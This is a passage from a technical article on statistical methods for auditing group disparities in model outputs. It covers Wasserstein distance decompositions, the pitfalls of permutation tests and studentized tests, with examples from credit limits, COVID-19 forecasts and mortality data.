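Doksum and Sievers used such bands to ask whether a medical treatment helps everyone and, if not, whom it helps. An auditor can use them to compare groups. If the whole band lies above zero, the second group has higher outputs at every rank. If no horizontal line fits inside the band, the groups differ by more than a shift, and if no straight line fits, they differ by more than a shift and a change of spread.

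They also proposed a band narrower than the KS band in the tails and a little wider in the middle, using the same weighting idea as the Anderson–Darling test. In their example, with 100 observations from each of two normal distributions that differ in mean and spread, this band correctly ruled out a pure shift and the KS band did not. The largest gaps in card limits are near the top, so the weighted band is the better choice there.

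### From a plot to a distance

The Wasserstein distance summarizes the plot in one number. In *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, Sauerberg (2026) explains it as the least work needed to move one pile of dirt into the shape of another. For numerical outputs, pairing people of equal rank takes the least work, so the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the average gap across ranks from the second section. It also equals the area between the two CDFs.

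If the CDFs never cross, W₁ equals the difference in means. For the ten applicants in the second section, both are 7.8. If the curves cross, let P be the area where one group is ahead and N the area where the other is. The difference in means is then |P − N|, while W₁ is P + N, so

W₁ = |difference in means| + 2 × (the smaller of P and N)

The last term is the disparity that a comparison of means would miss. Sauerberg calculated it for ages at death in 69,188 pairs of national populations. The survival curves crossed in about 60% of pairs, but the term averaged only 0.12 years out of a W₁ of 3.69 years. One exception was American and Czech men in 2019, who differed by 0.27 years in life expectancy but by 2.63 years in W₁, because Czech men survived better up to age 71 and American men did after that.

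P and N are worth reporting separately in a fairness audit. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) does this by dividing W₁ into a positive and a negative model bias, each measuring one group's disadvantage, after the auditor has specified whether high or low scores are favourable.

### Splitting the squared distance

The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, uses squared gaps, which allow an exact split into centre, spread and shape. For u from 0 to 1,

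W₂² = ∫ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du

Irpino and Verde (2011), in *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables*, prove the split in a few lines. Averaging a group's outputs over all ranks is the same as averaging over its members, so ∫F⁻¹(u) du = μ₁ and ∫F⁻¹(u)² du = μ₁² + σ₁², and similarly for G. Expanding the square therefore gives

W₂² = μ₁² + σ₁² + μ₂² + σ₂² − 2∫F⁻¹(u)G⁻¹(u) du

Let ρ be the correlation between the two quantile functions, that is, between the outputs of people at the same rank in each group:

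ρ = (∫F⁻¹(u)G⁻¹(u) du − μ₁μ₂)/(σ₁σ₂)

The remaining integral is then μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂. Substituting this, and adding and subtracting 2σ₁σ₂, gives

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

The terms measure differences in centre, spread and shape. *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that ρ is the highest correlation that any pairing of the two distributions can produce. The shape term is zero only when ρ = 1, which means the distributions are identical apart from their means and standard deviations.

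Two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different shapes. An exponential variable E with mean 1, for which P(E > x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0, has a long right tail, and its mirror image, 2 − E, has a long left tail. Both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, but their medians are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and 2 − ln 2 ≈ 1.31. Between 0 and 2, their CDFs differ by 1 − e^(−x) − e^(x−2). This difference is largest at x = 1, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is D = 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26.

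The average product of the two quantile functions is π²/6, or 1.645. Subtracting the product of the means gives ρ = 0.645. The terms for centre and spread are both zero, so the squared distance comes entirely from the shape term, which is 2 × (1 − 0.645) = 0.71.

Suppose group A's scores are distributed like 500 + 100E, which is the skewed group from the table of quantile differences, and group B's like 700 − 100E. Both groups average 600 with a standard deviation of 100. A lender that approves scores above 600 accepts 37% of A and 63% of B, while one that approves scores above 700 accepts 14% of A and none of B. An auditor who compared only means and variances would miss both disparities.

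Here is the split for several pairs of groups. The two rows on card limits use the lognormal example from the fourth section, and the ages at death come from Sauerberg.

| Groups | W₂ | Centre | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and shifted scores | 50 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reference and wider scores | 138 points | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Groups A and B | 84 points | 0% | 0% | 100% |
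| Card limits, dollars | $8,300 | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| Card limits, logarithms | 0.19 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ages at death, Japanese and US women, 2019 | 6.7 years | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Ages at death, England and Wales and Iceland, 1849 | 8.0 years | 0% | 46% | 54% |

The card limits show that the split, unlike D, depends on the scale. Dollars are the natural choice when the limit itself affects the customer. When only the ranking of scores matters, *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) describes a version of the distance that doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

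A large term isn't necessarily strong evidence of a difference. For Virginia's COVID-19 forecast, the spread term is (66 − 55)² = 121 and the centre term is (3 − 0)² = 9, yet only the difference in means was significant. Squaring also gives extreme errors a lot of weight. The Johns Hopkins forecast has a centre term of 36 and a spread term of 2,809, most of which may come from a few huge errors.

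### Direction and the meaning of "shape"

Squaring removes the signs, so the split doesn't show which group has the higher mean or the wider spread. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) keeps the direction by dividing W₁ into four parts, which measure how much higher, lower, more dispersed or less dispersed the first group is than the second.

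The method compares the middle portion of each group, such as the middle half, and repeats this for every portion from 0% to 100%. If one group's interval is longer, the difference in length counts as dispersion. If both ends of one interval are higher than the corresponding ends of the other, the smaller of the two gaps counts as shift at each end.

For groups A and B, the result looks quite different from the split of W₂²:

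| Portion of each group | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | B minus A at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half | 529 to 639 | 561 to 671 | +33 |
| Middle 80% | 511 to 730 | 470 to 689 | −41 |

The intervals always have the same length, so there is no dispersion. W₁ is 59 points, half from an upward shift of B relative to A and half from a downward shift. One method therefore classes the whole difference as shape, while the other classes it as shift. Sauerberg found a similar disagreement when comparing England and Wales with Iceland. Resin and colleagues' method classed 96% of W₁ as dispersion, while the split of W₂² classed more than half as shape. An auditor who reports either breakdown should name the method and publish the quantile differences, which don't depend on these labels.

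Resin and colleagues note that their method doesn't extend to KL divergence, which doesn't measure distances between outputs. If every woman's limit is $10,000 and every man's is $10,100, KL is infinite, as it would be if the men's limits were $50,000. W₁ is $100 in the first case and $40,000 in the second.

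## When do the follow-up tests themselves mislead?

After the Anderson–Darling test has rejected equality, Gursoy and Kakadiaris shuffle group labels to find out which moments differ. Shuffling gives exact p-values when the groups have the same distribution, but the rejection is evidence that they don't. A permutation test of the means can therefore reject too often or too rarely, and it can flag the wrong group.

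### How a permutation test works

For the ten applicants in the second section, group B's average score is 59.0 and group A's is 51.2. To test whether chance could explain the difference of 7.8 points, the auditor follows these steps:

1. Put all ten scores in one list and ignore the groups.
2. Label five scores "A" at random and the other five "B", then recalculate the difference in means.
3. Repeat this many times, or go through all 252 possible labellings.
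4. Calculate the share of labellings with an absolute difference of at least 7.8. This share is the p-value.

Here 36 of the 252 labellings qualify, so the p-value is 0.14.

With hundreds of people there are too many labellings to list, so the auditor uses a random sample of them. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, a review of these methods, count the real labelling as one of the sample. The p-value can then never be zero, and with 999 shuffles the smallest possible value is 0.001. (The algorithm that DiCiccio and colleagues print counts the shuffles that fall below the observed statistic, so anyone who copies it should reverse the comparison.)

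### Equal distributions or equal means?

Under the strong null hypothesis from the fourth section, both groups have the same distribution, so every labelling is equally likely and a 5% test rejects 5% of the time, whatever statistic the auditor chooses.

The auditor often cares about a weaker null hypothesis instead, such as equal means. Two groups can have equal means but different variances, and a shuffled group, which mixes people from both, then resembles neither. Chung and Romano (2013) prove in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests* that the false positive rate can then stay far from 5%, however large the sample.

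Shuffling the group labels assumes that they are exchangeable. For independent observations, this means that all groups have the same distribution, which is the strong null hypothesis that the Anderson–Darling test has just rejected. Gursoy and Kakadiaris decided against analysis of variance partly because it assumes equal variances, but their test of the means also needs equal variances unless the groups are the same size.

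### What shuffling does to the variance

Suppose two groups have equal means and variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the first group makes up a share p of all N people. Chung and Romano compare the true variance of the difference in sample means with its variance after shuffling. Multiplied by N, the two are:

true variance = σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)

variance after shuffling = σ₁²/(1 − p) + σ₂²/p

The second formula follows because both shuffled groups are random draws from the pooled data, which have variance pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₂². Dividing this variance by p for one group and by 1 − p for the other, then adding the two, gives a formula in which each group's original variance is divided by the other group's share.

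Subtracting the shuffled variance from the true one gives

(σ₁² − σ₂²)(1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p))

This is zero only if the variances are equal or the groups are the same size. If the smaller group varies more, shuffling underestimates the variation due to chance, so the test rejects too often. If the larger group varies more, the test rejects too rarely.

In the COVID-19 study, the smaller group of counties (N) had more widely spread errors for all five forecasts. For the Johns Hopkins forecast, the standard deviations were 59% in W counties and 112% in N counties, and W counties supplied 76% of the predictions. The true variance of the gap is proportional to 59²/0.76 + 112²/0.24 = 56,847, while the corresponding figure after shuffling is 31,009. A 1% test should reject when the gap exceeds 2.58 standard errors, but here it rejects at 2.58 × √(31,009/56,847) = 1.90, so it would reject by chance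 alone 5.7% of the time.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris did not make this calculation. The table extends it to all five forecasts, using their published figures and assuming 44,000 independent predictions for each:

| Forecast | Standard deviation, W and N | False positives of a 1% test | Observed gap in means | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 40%, 46% | 1.7% | 3 points | 6 |
| Facebook | 39%, 46% | 1.8% | 14 points | 28 |
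| Johns Hopkins | 59%, 112% | 5.7% | 6 points | 5 |
| Virginia | 55%, 66% | 1.9% | 3 points | 4 |
| Ensemble | 33%, 36% | 1.4% | 4 points | 10 |

These error rates alone don't overturn the reported differences in means, because every gap is well above 2.58 standard errors. The assumption that a county's errors are independent from week to week matters more. If each county's errors were the same every week, the standard error of the Johns Hopkins gap would be about 4.6 points instead of 1.1, and a 6-point gap would not be significant.

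The error grows when one group is very small. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) simulated groups of 20 and 980 people, with error variances of 5 and 1 respectively, and found that the plain permutation test rejected too often. By the formulas above, a 5% test would reject about 36% of the time. This is a serious problem for audits that compare a small minority with everyone else. The test can also reject far too rarely. If the Johns Hopkins forecast's wider errors were in the larger group, a 1% test would reject equal means only 0.05% of the time and could miss real gaps.

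### Naming the wrong group

After rejecting equal means, an auditor normally reports which group has the higher mean. A directional error occurs when the test rejects equality but the group with the higher sample mean has the lower population mean.

Suppose the true average error of the Johns Hopkins forecast were very slightly lower in N counties than in W counties. The 1% test would reject about 5.7% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases the sample mean would be higher in N counties. Almost 2.9% of the time, then, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the average error is higher in N counties, rather than the 0.5% that a 1% test should allow. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the probability of such a mistake can approach one half when the small group varies a lot and the large group hardly varies.

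In a bias audit, finding a gap in the wrong direction is worse than an ordinary false positive, because a lender might respond by raising limits for the group that is already ahead. Ritzwoller and colleagues also quote the statistician John Tukey, who argued in 1991 that any two effects differ at some decimal place, so the first question should be whether the direction can be determined from the data. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* has the auditor fix the adverse direction before testing, for example "women get lower limits". This keeps the auditor from choosing a direction to fit the data, but a test for that direction won't detect harm to men.

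### Studentizing the difference

The remedy is to divide the difference in means by an estimate of its own standard error:

S = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄, s² and n are each group's sample mean, sample variance and size. The auditor recalculates the whole ratio for every shuffle. Dividing all the differences by one fixed standard error would leave the p-value unchanged, because the observed and shuffled differences would shrink by the same factor.

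In large samples with equal means, S is approximately standard normal whatever the two variances are. Chung and Romano prove that this also holds after shuffling, so the shuffled values are a valid benchmark. The test remains exact when the two distributions are identical. DiCiccio and colleagues add that studentizing limits the chance of a directional error to half the significance level.

In 2013, Chung and Romano published a test for comparing means under acceptable assumptions, with a version for any number of groups. Gursoy and Kakadiaris wrote in 2022 that they knew of no such test for several means.

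Ritzwoller and colleagues tried both versions on the log earnings of 50,742 American workers, shifted so that men and women had the same mean. The variance was 0.531 for men and 0.392 for women. In samples of 100 people with varying shares of men, the plain test rejected too often, while the studentized test had about the right error rate. The plain test did worse when they cut the women's variance to a third of its real value. For a sample of 10 men and 90 women, the formulas above imply that a plain 5% test rejects about 8% of the time with the real variances and about 25% with the reduced one.

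Medians are harder to test than means, because plain shuffling can fail even with groups of equal size. The precision of a sample median depends on how many values lie close to it, which can differ between groups that have the same median. Chung and Romano simulated two normal distributions with the same median, one five times as wide as the other. With 401 observations in each group, a plain shuffling test at the 5% level wrongly rejected equal medians 22% of the time, and the studentized test did so 5% of the time. Studentizing did not fix the problem in small samples. With groups of 13 and 21, both tests wrongly rejected about 15% of the time.

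Chung and Romano find that, in large samples, the studentized permutation test detects small differences about as often as the standard test does. However, *FairTree* (2026), which presents a method for auditing a model's performance across subgroups, reports that one permutation test had almost no power to detect moderate gaps in average loss, although another test often found them. Given Chung and Romano's result, the problem is probably that particular procedure rather than permutation tests in general.

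### False alarms in simulated fairness audits

DiCiccio and colleagues measured how often a plain permutation test wrongly flags a model as biased. In one experiment, they tested whether a model's errors were correlated with a protected attribute, such as age on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 2,000 people, they drew a random error from a normal distribution and divided it by the square of the attribute. This made the errors vary much more among people with low values, but the correlation was still zero.

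FairTest, an open-source auditing package, tests the plain correlation by shuffling the data. At the 5% level, this method rejected zero correlation in 75% of the simulations, compared with 4% for the studentized correlation. The design is extreme, since errors at 0.1 on the scale are 100 times as wide as errors at 1. The errors do depend on the attribute, so FairTest detects a real disparity but wrongly reports it as a correlation.

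DiCiccio and colleagues also used an attribute that was never below 1. The spread of errors still depended on the attribute, but FairTest's method rejected only 1% of the time. The studentized version rejected 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an unrelated attribute. A correlation measures whether errors rise or fall with the attribute, so it is the wrong statistic for finding a difference in spread.

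Another of their experiments shows that the problem can occur even when the groups are the same size. Each group had 200 people, and about 80% of one group and 20% of the other were actual positives. The classifier missed 10% of the actual positives in both groups, so the false negative rates were equal. At the 5% level, a plain permutation test rejected 12% of the time and the studentized test rejected 5% of the time. A basic bootstrap, which resamples people within each group, rejected 11% of the time.

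The plain test fails here because a false negative rate uses only the actual positives, about 160 in one group and 40 in the other. After the group labels are shuffled, each group has about 100. The variance of the difference in rates is proportional to 1/160 + 1/40 = 0.031 in the real data but only 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.020 after shuffling. An audit of credit limits could have the same problem if it compared average errors only among customers able to repay more than $10,000, and one group had more of them. One solution is to shuffle group labels only among those customers, which keeps the number in each group fixed.

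### Skewness and kurtosis with heavy tails

In principle, an auditor can also studentize a difference in skewness or kurtosis, but estimating the standard error requires even higher moments. The standard error of a mean depends on the variance, that of a variance depends on the kurtosis, and that of a kurtosis depends on the eighth moment, which is the average of the deviations raised to the eighth power. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) has to assume a finite eighth moment for its large-sample results. A deviation ten times as large as another adds 100 million times as much to this average, so a few people with extreme errors can determine the estimate.

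Skewness and kurtosis don't exist when the tails are heavy enough. Suppose the share of people above x falls in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. De Michele and De Bartolo (2025), in *Skewness-Kurtosis*, point out that skewness does not exist if α is below 3, and kurtosis does not exist if α is below 4. Software still returns a number for any sample, but that number doesn't converge as the sample grows.

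*An Empirical Study of the Behaviour of the Sample Kurtosis* (2018) measured how sample kurtosis grows with sample size for stable distributions, which have very heavy tails and infinite variance when α is below 2. The average sample kurtosis rose by about 1 − α/2 with each additional observation. With α = 1.5, a group of 1,200 people would therefore have a sample kurtosis about 250 higher than a group of 200 with the same distribution.

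Sample size also matters when the moments exist, because the kurtosis of n observations can't exceed roughly n, and their skewness can't exceed roughly √n. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, drew 10,000 samples of 50 from a lognormal distribution with a skewness of 6.2 and a kurtosis of 114. The sample skewness averaged only 2.6 and the sample kurtosis only 11.8, and no sample of 50 can have a kurtosis above about 48. If an auditor compares 50 minority customers with 5,000 others, the larger group will usually have the higher kurtosis even if the distributions are identical. A permutation test allows for this because the shuffled groups keep their original sizes, but a reader who compares the two published values will be misled.

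Quantile-based measures of tail weight can be used even when moments don't exist, but they need reasonably large samples. In simulations with normal and moderately heavy-tailed data, *Inference for Quantile Measures of Kurtosis, Peakedness and Tail-weight* (2014) found that its confidence intervals behaved as expected with 400 or more observations. With very heavy tails, the method sometimes failed completely in smaller samples.

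### How many follow-up tests?

The Anderson–Darling test protects against false positives in the follow-up only when the distributions are identical. If they differ in variance alone, the test will almost certainly reject in a large sample, and the auditor will then also test the mean, skewness and kurtosis, each of which can produce a false positive.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris made 20 comparisons at the 1% level (four moments for each of five forecasts) and mention no correction for multiple testing. If all 20 null hypotheses were true and each test had the right error rate, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 20%. Holm's correction would compare the smallest p-value with 0.01/20 = 0.0005. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 1,999 shuffles, so their 100,000 are more than enough.

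Ten of the 20 differences were significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. The five differences in means would remain significant after one if the predictions were independent, because each is at least four standard errors from zero. Gursoy and Kakadiaris don't publish p-values, so readers can't check whether the four differences in variance and the one in skewness would too.

Holm's correction can be stricter than necessary when tests tend to reject together, which is likely here because all five forecasts covered much the same counties and weeks. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a "closure" method that accounts for this dependence. For example, an auditor who compares only means and variances reports a difference in means only if a test of equal means and a joint test of equal means and equal variances both reject. With four moments, eight tests must reject before the auditor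 can report that difference. A false positive is possible only if the joint test of all the true null hypotheses rejects, so its probability stays within the significance level if each joint test is valid.

### A test of equal means without shuffling

Li and colleagues avoid shuffling with their Wasserstein projection test. It measures the smallest change to people's characteristics, other than group membership, that would make the two groups' average predictions equal. For a linear model, the test statistic is

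T = p(1 − p)d²/‖ρ‖²

where d is the difference in average predictions, p is one group's share and ‖ρ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. If the coefficients are large, small changes in people's characteristics are enough to close the gap.

When the means are equal and the sample is large, N × T behaves like a constant times the square of a standard normal variable, so the auditor can calculate a p-value directly. Dividing N × T by that constant gives S², the square of the studentized difference. For linear models, the test is therefore a large-sample studentized test in another form, and it should cope with groups of different sizes and variances. (The shortened formula that Li and colleagues print for the constant doesn't subtract the mean prediction. Taken literally, it would change the p-value if every prediction rose by ten points, so an auditor should use their general formula.)

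In simulations with linear models, Li and colleagues found their test more powerful than a permutation test once the sample exceeded 90 people, though the permutation test did slightly better for small effects. Their test also produced fewer false positives in almost every setting. These results are little evidence about the failures described above, because the simulated groups were always the same size. Each setting also had only 100 repetitions, so the measured false positive rate could easily be 3% or 7% when the true rate was 5%.

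For the pupils' grades in the fifth section, Li and colleagues tested six models in each subject. None of the gaps between girls and boys was significant for mathematics, but all six were for Portuguese:

| Model | Girls' average prediction minus boys' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Ridge regression | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Lasso regression | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Support vector, linear | 0.33 | 0.03 |
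| Support vector, radial | 0.25 | Below 0.005 |
| Support vector, polynomial | 0.32 | Below 0.005 |

Five models predict higher grades for girls and one, lasso, predicts higher grades for boys. The p-values don't reflect the direction because T squares the difference. Lasso also has a smaller p-value than linear regression, although its gap is less than a fifth as large. The figures imply a standard error of about 0.03 points for lasso and 0.16 for linear regression, probably because lasso shrinks coefficients towards zero, which makes pupils' predictions more alike.

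Li and colleagues don't correct for running 12 tests across the two subjects. With Holm's correction at the 5% level, at most two results, those with p-values below 0.005, would remain significant. A school that had chosen one model in advance wouldn't need this correction, but lasso and linear regression would lead it to opposite conclusions about which sex the model favours.
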